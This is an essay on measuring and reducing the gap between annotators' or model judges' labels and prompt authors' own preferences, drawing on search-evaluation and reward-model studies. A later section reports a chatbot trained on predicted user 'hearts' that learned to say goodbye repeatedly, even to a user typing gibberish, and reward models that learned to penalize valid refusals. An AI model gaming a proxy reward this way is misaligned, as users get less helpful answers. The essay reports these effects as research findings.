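Specialists help most when an ordinary annotator can't understand the request. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney and colleagues, 2008) compared specialists with generalists on queries that, according to Chouldechova and Mease, were about programming and biomedicine. The generalists gave shallower and less accurate ratings. They also disagreed more about what the queries meant, and often seemed to give up and look for matching keywords.

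The specialists in that study hadn't written the queries either, so it shows that they understood the subject better, but not that they knew what the searchers wanted. Bailey and colleagues directly compared experts (silver judges) and non-experts (bronze) with the people who wrote the topics (gold). Agreement was low among all three groups, but the experts agreed with the topic writers more than the non-experts did.

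Clough, Sanderson and colleagues, in *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment* (2013), show what a generalist can miss. They compared two search engines at the UK National Archives, using 48 popular queries. One expert and 73 crowd workers judged the top ten results from each engine, with about ten workers judging each list. The expert had run search at the archive for about three years and had sometimes answered enquiries from the public.

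The expert judged 81% of the better engine's results relevant and 51% of the other's, a gap of 30 points. The crowd's figures were 77% and 63%, a gap of only 14 points. Crowd workers also said they would be almost equally satisfied with the two engines' results (4.18 and 4.08 out of 5), while the expert rated them 3.90 and 2.60. The crowd cost $43 in total, and the expert cost $106.

Nobody asked the people who typed the queries what they were looking for. A member of the archive's staff wrote descriptions of what they wanted after looking at the results. The expert might have been stricter than a typical visitor, but I find the expert's verdict more believable, partly because this person knew both the archive's users and its documents. A project hiring specialists should also look for people who know its users. For example, a cardiologist who sees patients has a better idea of why people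 ask about coffee than one who works only in a laboratory.

Crowd workers also disagreed more with each other on queries where their average was further from the expert's score (a correlation of 0.54). A project can therefore start with crowd workers and send the prompts they disagree about to a specialist. This won't catch prompts that all the workers misread in the same way.

Matching annotators to authors by age, gender and race barely helped the annotators read the authors' emotions. It makes more sense to match on the user's need, for example by having people with high blood pressure judge answers for people with high blood pressure. Letting annotators pick their own tasks is a simple way to approximate this. In a study that Chouldechova and Mease describe, assessors who chose queries from a list said they knew more about them than assessors who were randomly assigned the same queries.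 They were also less likely to change their minds about what a query meant after judging the results. The study didn't test whether their judgments were more accurate.

### Model judges in search after Bing

Bing's result is old, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was. Search researchers still disagree about how much to rely on model judges. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, note that models can equal or exceed human annotators' accuracy, citing Bing as an example. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes research in which models' judgments correlated strongly with those of trained assessors and were generally better than those of crowds, but concludes that relying heavily on models "remains risky." *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) adds that models often contradict themselves less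 than human annotators do.

Most of this evidence compares models with other third parties. It is good reason to replace a typical crowd worker with a model, especially when the model costs a twentieth as much, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model understands users.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes a deeper objection. A search engine and a model judge both predict which pages are relevant to a query. If the engine ranked pages with the same model that judged them, it would get an excellent score whether or not searchers were happy. The paper concludes that models should help human assessors use their time better instead of replacing them. This seems right to me about the final standard, since a model's labels can't show what the model itself misses. The objection is weaker when models produce routine labels that are regularly checked against people's, as Bing did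 every week.

*LLMs as Assessors* discusses having models label the cases where their confidence is high and humans label the rest. That would save money, but a model could label the general answer about coffee as better with high confidence. A project would need to check that confidence against users' judgments before relying on it.

Models also don't always err in the same direction. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes models that rate pages too generously, but GPT-4 was too strict in the TREC-Robust test, even when using the best of the 32 prompts. It judged 44% of the documents not relevant, while the people who wrote the topics judged 33% not relevant.

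A page can also be relevant without being useful, for example because the searcher has already read it. For pages that outsiders had called relevant but searchers hadn't found useful, Dewan and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' scores and the searchers' (−0.13 to 0.13). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting pages with low usefulness ratings leaves little variation to predict, and the correlations were nearly as low for pages that were both relevant and useful.

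### The conversation, or a summary of it

The easiest information to give any annotator is the rest of the conversation, which the project usually has already. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how much of it crowd workers need. They showed workers replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended movies to another, and asked whether each reply was relevant and how useful it was. Workers judging usefulness also saw what the user said next. Each row of the table gives Cohen's kappa between workers who had the same information.

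| What workers saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request or stated preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user needed | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The user's own first request did better than anything GPT-4 wrote, and a simple search for phrases such as "looking for" found it. The first request worked partly because these users tended to want the same kind of movie throughout. In a conversation where someone starts with a recipe and ends up planning a party, the first request would be misleading. Workers also complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions.

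Workers who saw less of the conversation gave more positive ratings, apparently because they had no evidence against the reply. This could inflate ratings in chatbot evaluations, since an answer that ignores something the user said earlier looks fine to an annotator who never saw that message.

Kappas of 0.64 and 0.56 would pass as respectable in many projects, but the table measures agreement between workers, and Siro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ratings from the users. Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation and workers who saw all of it gave the same usefulness label to only 14.6% of the replies. At most one group can have matched the user on the other 85.4%, so the two groups' average accuracy can't have been higher than 14.6% + 85.4% / 2, or about 57%, whatever the users thought.

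Dewan and colleagues compared language models' labels with searchers' own ratings. The models judged each clicked page either alone or together with the rest of the search session. On the dataset with shorter sessions, the added context raised GPT-4o mini's correlation with the searchers from 0.29 to 0.37, and the four other models improved too. On the dataset with longer sessions, it hardly helped GPT-4o mini, and two of the other models got slightly worse.

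### The user's next message

If the conversation continued, the user's next message is already available, though someone has to check that it is a reaction to the answer. In a second paper from 2024, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro and colleagues had crowd workers and a language model rate 100 movie recommendations with and without the user's next message. In one example, the user asks for something "light but thought-provoking," like *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and gets *The Matrix*. The user replies that this isn't what they had in mind and asks for Christopher Nolan movies. Workers who saw this reply rated the recommendation as less useful.

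Across the 100 recommendations, seeing the user's next message changed workers' average ratings of usefulness, and workers agreed more when the original request was vague or complicated. The change in ratings isn't surprising, since the instructions told workers to rely on that message when judging usefulness. The change is still an improvement if the user says plainly what was wrong, because model judges that didn't see the user's complaint often preferred answers that left the problem unfixed.

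The user may also have changed their mind. Nolan's movies aren't especially light, so the second request might be a new one rather than a clarification of the first. The user's next message is only about the answer they saw, so if a project compares that answer with a new one, the message may mention the old answer's faults but not the new one's. Annotators should use the message as a clue to what the user needed, then look for problems in both answers.

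### Personas and invented context

When nothing more is known about the user, a project can invent details. It can give annotators a persona, which is a short description of a user such as "a beginner learning Python," and ask them to judge the answers from that person's point of view. Malaviya and colleagues used a list of invented facts for the same purpose. For each query, language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers, such as whether the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure. Human evaluators checked both responses against the answer chosen for each question before saying which response they preferred.

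With these facts, agreement between human evaluators rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on which models they compared and whether the models had also seen the facts. Only one of the six increases was statistically significant. The scores were low. They measured how often the three evaluators of a query matched the majority. Three people choosing at random, and calling a tie one time in ten, would score about 69%. Evaluators scored 66% to 71% without the facts, which is about what chance would predict, and 71% to 76% with them.

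Giving context to the human evaluators alone did not change which model they preferred in any of the three pairs. For example, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context and by 51% to 40.9% with it. They preferred GPT-4o, by 53% to 33%, only when the models had also received the context and written new responses. When the judges were models, giving context to the judges alone changed the winner in all three pairs.

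*From Feelings to Metrics*, a 2026 study of how people informally test models, found a similar pattern. The researchers wrote four personas, from beginner to advanced developer, and had model judges compare answers to coding problems from each persona's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o only 9% of the time on the original problems. It won 94% of the time when the researchers rewrote the problems to include the beginner's needs, but only 8% when they reworded them neutrally. The judges had the persona in every case, so the difference must have come mainly from the new prompts and the answers to them.

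A project should therefore distinguish between giving context only to annotators, which helps them judge the answer the user received, and also giving it to the chatbot, which tests how the chatbot would do if the prompt included that context.

#### When the persona is wrong

An invented persona replaces the person who wrote the prompt with a fictional one. If a project tells every annotator that the person asking about coffee is pregnant, they will probably all choose the answer that covers pregnancy. Their agreement will rise, but their labels will be wrong if the real person has high blood pressure.

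How often a guess must be right to be worth making depends on what it does when it is wrong. Suppose annotators match the author 65% of the time with no context, 90% with correct context and 40% with incorrect context. If the invented context is correct with probability c, they will match the author with probability

0.90c + 0.40(1 − c)

This is higher than 0.65 only if c is more than one half. With five equally likely reasons for asking about coffee, a persona picked at random would be right 20% of the time, and the match rate would fall to 50%.

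Malaviya and colleagues had people check their invented facts, and the checkers found about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic. Someone could plausibly have given those answers, but the check doesn't show whether the person who typed the query would have. *From Feelings to Metrics* has the same limitation, because no beginner said which answers they preferred. Graduate students judged the answers on the beginner's behalf, and agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original problems.

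Balepur and colleagues provide a rare comparison between invented and real users. Their report-writing tool makes some suggestions that are tailored to the reader's profile and others that are generic. Model judges that saw an invented reader's profile picked the tailored suggestions 91% to 95% of the time. Five real researchers who tried an early version liked about 60% of each kind. The sample is tiny, and choosing between two sets of suggestions isn't the same as liking each one, but the results suggest that a judge can recognize what fits a profile without knowing what the person would want.

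Models can also misuse an accurate persona. Zhang and colleagues found that several model judges gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning," even if the rest of the answer wasn't adapted to that person. Human annotators hardly cared about such mentions, and users can find them robotic or intrusive. GPT-5.4 was close to the humans, though, and one Claude model marked such answers down. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether judges catch the opposite mistake, where an answer should have used something in the user's history but didn't. Given the full history, two human annotators each caught 94.4% of these, and the best model judge with published results caught 63.9%.

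Invented context is fine when a project doesn't claim to know what the author wanted. Annotators can answer a clear question such as "Which answer is better for someone with high blood pressure?" without knowing who typed the prompt. The project should then report the result as applying to people with high blood pressure, because reporting it as what users prefer would be misleading.

### The author's own description

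Asking the person who wrote the prompt to describe what they wanted avoids this problem, but someone has to contact them. Thomas and colleagues used a public collection that allows a direct test, because each topic's author had also written a narrative explaining which documents would count as relevant. For the query "hubble telescope achievements," the author explained that they wanted scientific achievements, so a page only about the telescope's faults and repairs doesn't count.

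Adding the narrative to GPT-4's prompt raised its kappa with the authors by only 0.06 on average. A shorter description added 0.01. Asking the model to score each document's topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall score added 0.21.

These figures suggest that project teams shouldn't expect too much from descriptions. But the telescope query already conveys most of what its author wanted, and Thomas and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's background knowledge may have filled in the rest. Background knowledge can't reveal that the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure. I expect a description would help far more with a prompt like that, although this test can't confirm it.

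Human annotators may also gain more than GPT-4 did. Clough and colleagues report that generalists in Kinney and colleagues' study rated results more accurately after specialists described what the searcher was looking for. In Wakeling and colleagues' study, outsiders given detailed descriptions by the searchers did well on subjects they knew almost nothing about.

It helps to ask prompt writers about things an annotator can't see. *From Feelings to Metrics* surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, about how they judge models. Most mentioned correctness (92%) and clarity (59%), which an annotator can often assess. But 41% also mentioned whether the answer fits their way of working, which an annotator can't assess without knowing how they work. It is therefore more useful to ask prompt writers what they will do with the answer than to ask them what makes a good answer.

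### A checklist from the author

The most expensive option is to have the prompt's author list what a good answer must do. An annotator can then check each item instead of imagining what the author would think. None of these studies tested whether author-written lists bring annotators' judgments closer to the author's, so the case for them is indirect.

Scoring two qualities separately produced an improvement of 0.21. Thomas and colleagues think that breaking the task into steps mattered more than which qualities they chose, and a checklist also breaks the task into steps. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (2025) also found that models labeled usefulness better with a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, evaluators' agreement scores reached 77% to 83% when one response satisfied more of the listed facts than the other. Those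 were probably easier cases, and the facts were invented, but the evaluators were clearly able to use them.

Approving a list takes the author less time than writing one. Readers using Balepur and colleagues' tool can delete or edit its suggestions, such as adding a section on metrics, before it starts writing. A project could build checklists by letting authors edit suggested items in the same way. But authors may accept plausible items they don't much care about and not notice what is missing, so they should say what they want in their own words before seeing any suggestions.

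Authors should also finish the list before they read the answers, or they may just describe the answer they liked. Annotators should still give an overall judgment, because an answer can satisfy every item and still be badly written. Bing asks its annotators to rate several qualities first, but doesn't require the overall score to be the average of those ratings.

### A worked briefing

Suppose a project reaches the person who typed "Is coffee good for you?" soon afterward, and asks why they wanted to know and what they would do with the answer. The briefing for annotators might look like this:

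| Part of the briefing | What annotators read |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Is coffee good for you?" There were no earlier messages. |
| The person's own words | "My doctor says my blood pressure is high. I drink four cups a day and want to know if I should cut down." |
| What we don't know | Their age, how high their blood pressure is, and whether they take medication. Please don't guess. |
| The person's checklist | The answer must discuss coffee and high blood pressure. It must help them decide about four cups a day. They would like it to be short. |
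| Your task | Check each answer against the list. Then choose the one this person would prefer, even if you would prefer the other. If you can't tell, say so and write down what you would need to know. |
| What to leave out | Don't judge whether the medical claims are true. A cardiologist will check them separately. |

Answer A, about antioxidants and alertness, fails both required items. Answer B covers blood pressure and says who should cut down, so it passes the first and at least partly passes the second. Annotators who would have picked A for a general reader now have a good reason to pick B.

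The second required item is there because an answer could mention blood pressure in its first line and then continue with general facts. The list of unknowns should discourage annotators from filling in missing details by imagining a typical coffee drinker. The checklist gives them something to judge by other than their own preferences. Telling them to ignore those preferences will probably help only a little, since people deciding for a spouse couldn't fully set aside their own wishes.

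If the project can't reach the author, it should leave out the person's words and the checklist instead of inventing them. Annotators could judge which answer is better for a healthy adult who wants general facts and, separately, for someone with high blood pressure. If the same answer wins both times, the missing information may not matter much for this pair. If different answers win, the project should report both results and record that it doesn't know which answer the author would have preferred.

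## Checking whether disagreement changes the result

Even well-chosen and well-briefed annotators will misjudge some prompts. If the goal is only to learn which of two systems users prefer, many mistakes are tolerable as long as they don't favor one system.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two systems, A and B, answer many prompts, and nobody calls a tie. The prompts' authors prefer A's answer 54% of the time and B's 46% of the time, so A leads by 8 percentage points. Annotators then judge the same answers. Whichever system the author preferred, they pick the other one 25% of the time. A keeps three quarters of its 54% and gains a quarter of B's 46%:

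0.54 × 0.75 + 0.46 × 0.25 = 0.52

A still wins, but its lead has shrunk to 4 points. In general, if authors prefer A by a margin d, and annotators flip each judgment with the same probability e, the margin in the annotators' labels is

(1 − 2e)d

This has the same sign as d whenever e is below one half, so with enough labels the right system comes out ahead. As in the Google experiments, the number of labels needed grows with 1 divided by the margin squared, so annotators have to supply about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many as authors would. That is about 1.6 times as many when e is 0.10, four times at 0.25 and 25 times at 0.40. In the example, it would take about 600 labels from authors or 2,400 from annotators.

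Now suppose that annotators go against the author on 28% of the prompts where the author preferred A, but on only 22% of the prompts where the author preferred B. A's share becomes

0.54 × 0.72 + 0.46 × 0.22 = 0.49

and B wins. Annotators match authors about 75% of the time in both cases, so the agreement rate gives no warning. More labels make things worse. With about 9,600 of them, the project would report a statistically significant win for the wrong system.

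If a is the flip rate against A and b is the flip rate against B, the margin in the labels is

(1 − a − b)d + (b − a)

The first part is the prompt authors' real preference, shrunk by the annotators' errors, and the second is the annotators' lean. As long as a and b add up to less than 1, the prompt authors prefer A if A's margin in the labels is larger than that lean, b − a. If A wins by 4 points, the result holds unless the annotators lean toward A by 4 points or more. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by about 70 points. To overturn that result, labelers would have had to lean toward InstructGPT by as much, for example by flipping 75% of the preferences for GPT-3 and 5% of those for InstructGPT.

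Annotators' judgments can lean toward B even if they have no particular liking for it. A might do best on prompts like the coffee question, where it guesses the missing context, while B does best on prompts that state the need plainly. Annotators would then miss more of A's wins because those wins are harder to see. Something like this may have happened in the sixth Google experiment, where outsiders disliked a change that query owners were neutral about.

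### Search rankings under different judges

Search researchers have tested how much real disagreement matters, mostly at TREC, a series of evaluations organized by the US standards agency NIST. There, many search systems answer the same topics, and assessors judge the documents they return. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether new assessors would change the ranking of the systems.

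For TREC-4, the person who wrote each topic judged its documents, and two other assessors then judged a sample of them again. The writer and the first assessor both accepted only 42% of the documents that at least one of them accepted. For the writer and the second assessor, the figure was 49%. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) notes that the sample contained an unusually large share of relevant documents, and estimates about 30% and 35% for all the judged documents.

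Yet the ranking hardly moved. Voorhees compared rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), which is

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.938, so about 3% of pairs of systems changed places. Among the 33 systems that searched the full TREC-4 collection, that would be about 16 of the 528 pairs. NIST reports similar results for other query sets, measures and types of assessor.

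According to the 2012 estimates, the first outsider rejected about half of the documents that the topic's writer had accepted, and accepted about 5% of those that the writer had rejected. Relevant documents were so rare that this 5% made up more than half of the documents the outsider accepted. The ranking of systems still held because an outsider who is too strict or too lenient can affect every system in much the same way. A general bias toward marking documents relevant is therefore much less likely to distort a ranking than a bias toward one system.

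Lesk and Salton found the same pattern in the 1960s and offered two further explanations, which Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues recount in *Assessors Agreement* (2016). A system's score is an average over many queries, and people disagree mainly about borderline documents.

Leniency can sometimes disrupt the ranking of systems, though. *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) simulated assessors who made large, systematic errors. The ranking stayed stable with strict assessors but not with lenient ones. This is probably because the few documents a strict assessor accepts are mostly relevant, whereas a lenient assessor can accept more irrelevant documents than relevant ones. The simulated errors may also have been more severe than real ones, which tend to involve borderline documents.

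Chandar, Webber and Carterette note in *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement* that disagreement has a major effect on estimates of how good a single system is, even when it barely affects comparisons between systems. A project that wants to report that users are happy with 80% of a chatbot's answers therefore can't rely on the stable rankings in the TREC results, and would need some labels from users to correct the figure.

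### When the judges know less

The assessors in Voorhees's study had similar backgrounds. Bailey and colleagues tested assessors with different backgrounds, using the gold, silver and bronze judges described earlier. Palotti and colleagues report the figures for 33 topics and two measures of search quality. Replacing gold judges with silver ones gave a τ of 0.96 or 0.94, depending on the measure, so only 2% or 3% of pairs of systems changed places. Replacing them with bronze judges gave 0.73 or 0.66, so about 14% or 17% of pairs did.

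Bailey and colleagues describe the differences as consistent but small, yet conclude that bronze judges may not be able to substitute for the others. That conclusion seems better supported than their description of the differences as small. For a team choosing between two systems, a one-in-six chance that the judges will reverse the order is a serious risk.

Palotti and colleagues then ran their own test with searches about medical symptoms. Paid medical students had judged the results, and unpaid medical students and laypeople judged many of them again. The table shows how closely the ranking of 42 sets of search results based on the new labels matched the ranking based on the paid students' labels. All three measures give higher scores for returning relevant pages but weight those pages differently.

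| Labels used instead | Precision of the top ten | Average precision | Rank-biased precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second paid student's, where available | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Unpaid medical students' | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Laypeople's | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Random labels | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Random labels gave a τ of 0.60 on average precision, almost as high as the unpaid students' 0.64. A seemingly high τ can therefore provide very little information about quality, so a project should calculate the τ for random labels before relying on its own.

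On average, the unpaid students gave higher relevance ratings than each of the five paid students they were compared with. The unpaid students judged whether a page matched the words of the query, while the paid students considered whether it supported the right diagnosis. The unpaid students had no training for the task and had to work quickly in class, so their medical knowledge didn't help as much as it might have.

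Palotti and colleagues conclude that disagreement within a group has little effect on the ranking and disagreement between groups has a large one. The second conclusion is convincing, but the test behind the first is weak because only 13 of the 66 queries had labels from two paid students. Swapping those labels left most of the data unchanged, so it was unlikely to change the ranking much. The paid students also weren't the searchers, so the study can't show which group's ranking the people with the symptoms would have agreed with.

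### Close competitors

A ranking of many systems usually includes some that are much better than others, as the *VisionArena* leaderboards did, and almost any judge will order those correctly. The table shows how quickly the order becomes less reliable as two systems get closer in quality, assuming that annotators flip 25% of judgments on average.

| Authors who prefer A | A's share if flips are symmetrical | Labels needed from authors | Labels needed from annotators | Flips against A and B that produce a tie |
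|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | about 20 | about 90 | 35% and 15% |
| 60% | 55% | about 90 | about 380 | 30% and 20% |
| 54% | 52% | about 600 | about 2,400 | 27% and 23% |
| 51% | 50.5% | about 9,600 | about 38,400 | 25.5% and 24.5% |

If 51% of prompt authors prefer A, an annotator bias of one percentage point toward B is enough to produce a tie, and few projects could detect a bias that small. Annotators would have to be heavily biased to produce a tie if 70% of authors preferred A.

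Kendall's τ hides this problem because it counts every pair equally. If ten systems keep their order except that the first and second swap, τ is still about 0.96, even though a team choosing one system to release would pick the wrong one.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the old findings hold for modern search systems. Eight search researchers rejudged the passages for 43 queries from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, with two researchers per query. The original assessors had used four grades of relevance, and the queries came without any description of what the searcher wanted.

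Agreement between the original and new labels was very low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades and 0.28 to 0.31 when the grades were merged into two. For a query about whether an airport is in "main paris," both new annotators thought the searcher wanted to know the distance, but one accepted passages that merely placed the airport near Paris and the other rejected them.

The overall ranking was nevertheless fairly stable, with a τ of 0.88 to 0.90, so 5% or 6% of pairs changed places. Parry and colleagues made 10,000 sets of labels by mixing the annotators' judgments in different ways, and counted how often each pair of systems swapped. But some pairs swapped often despite a fairly large average gap between them, typically when one used a large language model and the other a smaller neural network. Systems that used language models, or were trained using them, changed rank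 the most.

A chatbot evaluation's result is fragile when the gap between the systems is small, but also when the systems differ in kind, because annotators' habits can then affect one more than the other. Annotators who strongly prefer long answers may have little effect on a comparison between two versions of a chatbot that write in the same style, but they could easily decide one between a terse chatbot and a chatty one.

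Parry and colleagues also treated the new annotators like a search engine, ranking the passages by the annotators' average grade. This human ranking scored 0.81 against the original labels, on a measure of the top ten results where 1 is perfect. The best search systems score 0.78 to 0.80, which is too close to separate them from the humans, so they predict the original assessors' judgments about as well as other people do.

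A system that scored well above 0.81 might be better at search, or it might only have learned the original assessors' preferences. Parry and colleagues suspect the second, and suggest that test collections can expire. Their suspicion is reasonable, though a system could in principle be better than another human at working out what the assessors wanted.

The queries came from Bing's logs, so the original assessors hadn't typed them. The stable ranking shows that one group of outsiders can often replace another for comparing search systems. The people who typed the queries might still have ranked the systems differently, particularly near the top. Voorhees's study is better evidence on that point because its original assessors had written the topics themselves, although for a test.

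### Why training tolerates less error

Random errors do limited harm to a reward model. They pull its estimate of each preference toward 50%, but with enough data the answer that authors prefer still gets the higher score. Systematic errors are more dangerous in training than in a ranking, which compares answers that already exist. Training searches for new answers that score higher, and one way to score higher is to do more of whatever the labels overvalue.

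*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides an unusually clear example, with labels from users. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart.

The predicted score worked very well for comparing systems. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave.

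The researchers then made the predictions part of the chatbot's training goal, along with a helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, and a safety score. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts received, and each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in users' hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
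|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Training on hearts therefore taught the model to say goodbye more often, as the "bye" column shows. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

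The reward model presumably also favored farewells when it compared the ten earlier versions. This did no visible harm, probably because nothing had pushed those versions to say goodbye too often. Han and colleagues also found that hearts and helpfulness were generally correlated, yet training more strongly for hearts lowered the helpfulness score. Two measures can agree on ordinary answers but diverge once a model is trained to increase one of them.

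The 28% increase in hearts is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%.

The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because the score predicts what expert annotators would choose. The replies may have become less useful, or the annotators may have undervalued warmth that users enjoyed. The second explanation is at least plausible for role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where hearts from users increased most. Han and colleagues didn't ask users how helpful the replies were, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

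#### A few hundred one-sided labels

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) judged answers by what users wrote next. A language model sorted each follow-up message in conversations from WildChat, a public collection, into one of five levels, from rejection of the answer to clear satisfaction with it. In a first sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After discarding the neutral messages and recovering some cases of implied approval, the researchers had about 186,000 labeled answers.

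Some of the negative labels came from users whom the chatbot had rightly refused to help. These users may have reported their dissatisfaction accurately, but a reward model trained on their labels will learn to penalize refusals. The researchers found and corrected only 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the total. In a comparison of two systems, that many wrong labels could change the margin by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

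In training they made a large difference. The test was whether the smaller of two reward models scored a proper refusal above an answer that the chatbot shouldn't have given. It did so 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. Without the correction, the model had become biased against refusals, so its accuracy also rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right choice. Its accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed (79.3% and 80.0%), so anyone who checked only that would have missed the problem.

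The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Leaving out the implied approval also lowered accuracy on refusals, to 68.3%, and leaving out both steps gave 39.7%, which is higher than when only the correction was left out. It seems that any change to the data can have a large effect on refusal accuracy. Han and colleagues saw the same bias against valid refusals in their predicted hearts. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to counter the bias.

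#### Users' reactions compared with preference pairs

Peng and colleagues compared their reward models with eight others trained on pairs of answers, the kind of data annotators usually supply. The larger of their two models had mixed results.

| Test | Trained on users' reactions | Range of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (general) | 86.0% | 84.8% to 95.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard (facts against attractive style) | 69.7% | 42.1% to 62.8% |
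| PPE (correct answers) | 65.6% | 60.6% to 64.4% |
| PPE (human preferences) | 62.5% | 59.2% to 64.6% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7% to 70.2% |

The clearest advantage is on RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a reward model prefers a factual answer to a wrong one with a more appealing style. Three of the eight other models scored below 50%, which is worse than chance. They had apparently learned to reward style for its own sake, a systematic error that training would exploit. Peng and colleagues think users' reactions protect against this because people complain when a long answer is wrong.

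That may be right, but the reward models also started from different language models, so the difference can't be attributed to the type of label alone. The new model was in the middle of the range on human preferences, where labels from users might be expected to help most. The labels also still depended on a third party, because a language model had interpreted the users' messages.

When Peng and colleagues drew the same amount of data from ten times as many users, the reward models consistently improved. This suggests that it helps to collect labels from a variety of people, whether they are users or annotators, because no single person's habits can dominate.

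Neither source is safe to optimize without limit, because models trained on preference pairs can give style too much weight, and scores based on users' reactions can be too high for farewells and too low for refusals. A project that trains on either should check its labels separately for each kind of prompt, since an average can hide an error that affects only one kind. It should also keep some judgments out of training to test the chatbot, because the score the chatbot was trained to raise can rise even when its answers get worse.

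Han and colleagues limited the problem mainly by trying different weights and preferring the smaller one. They also suggest, but didn't test, counting predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. A chatbot could then say goodbye to someone who was leaving, but it would gain nothing by saying it to someone who had just asked a question.

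## Measuring the gap on your own data and correcting for it

All the gaps described so far come from other people's prompts and annotators. A project can measure its own by asking a few hundred users to judge answers to their own prompts, then having annotators judge the same answers:

1. Sort recent prompts by type of task and draw a random sample from each type. Draw from all users, not just those who press a feedback button.
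2. Ask each prompt's author to judge the answer soon after reading it. If its effects appear only in use, ask again later.
3. Give annotators the same answers and the same question, without telling them what the author chose or which system wrote the answer. They should see only what they would see in their normal work.
4. A few days later, have some authors judge the same answers again without seeing their earlier choices.
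5. For each type of task, compare authors with annotators, annotators with each other, and authors with themselves.

With 100 prompts of one type and agreement around 75%, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to detect a 20-point difference between code and personal advice, but not a 5-point one. Asking many authors about one or two prompts each is better than asking a few authors about dozens, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

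If the annotator is a model, the project should run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries, GPT-5.2 chose the same answer in both orders for only 77.7% of pairs. Its confidence ratings were little help in predicting whether it matched the participant, since they averaged 76.6 out of 100 when it did and 73.8 when it didn't.

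The comparison should also cover the direction of the errors. Among pairs where participants had a strong preference, GPT-5.2 chose the answer written with personal notes 67.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% for participants. Errors this one-sided can reverse a ranking, and anyone relying on GPT-5.2 here would have concluded that personalization was popular.

### Permission, privacy and missing replies

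People who type private questions into a chatbot may not expect strangers to read them, so a project needs their permission before showing their prompts to annotators. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave informed consent, could edit the profile that ChatGPT wrote about them, and never uploaded their full chat histories. ChatGPT was instructed to leave out names, employers and contact details. The researchers also plan to replace identifying details with placeholders before releasing any data, using the same placeholder in the prompt, the notes and both answers. They apply the same rules to anyone else a participant mentions.

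Removing a detail from a prompt can also remove the reason for a preference. The researchers withhold a comparison when this happens, which is sensible because annotators would otherwise be judging a different prompt. But the remaining prompts will tend to depend less on personal circumstances, so the measured gap will probably be smaller than the true one.

You can check whether the prompts shared with annotators represent the rest by asking authors for two separate permissions, one to record their rating and one to show their prompt to annotators. If authors who give only the first are much less satisfied than those who give both, the shared prompts aren't representative.

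Other exclusions can matter too. The same study used only the first message of each conversation, skipped any that needed an attachment or earlier context, and dropped 151 of 972 judgments for reasons such as failed attention checks. These choices were reasonable for a study of memory, but first messages would show little about how annotators handle long conversations.

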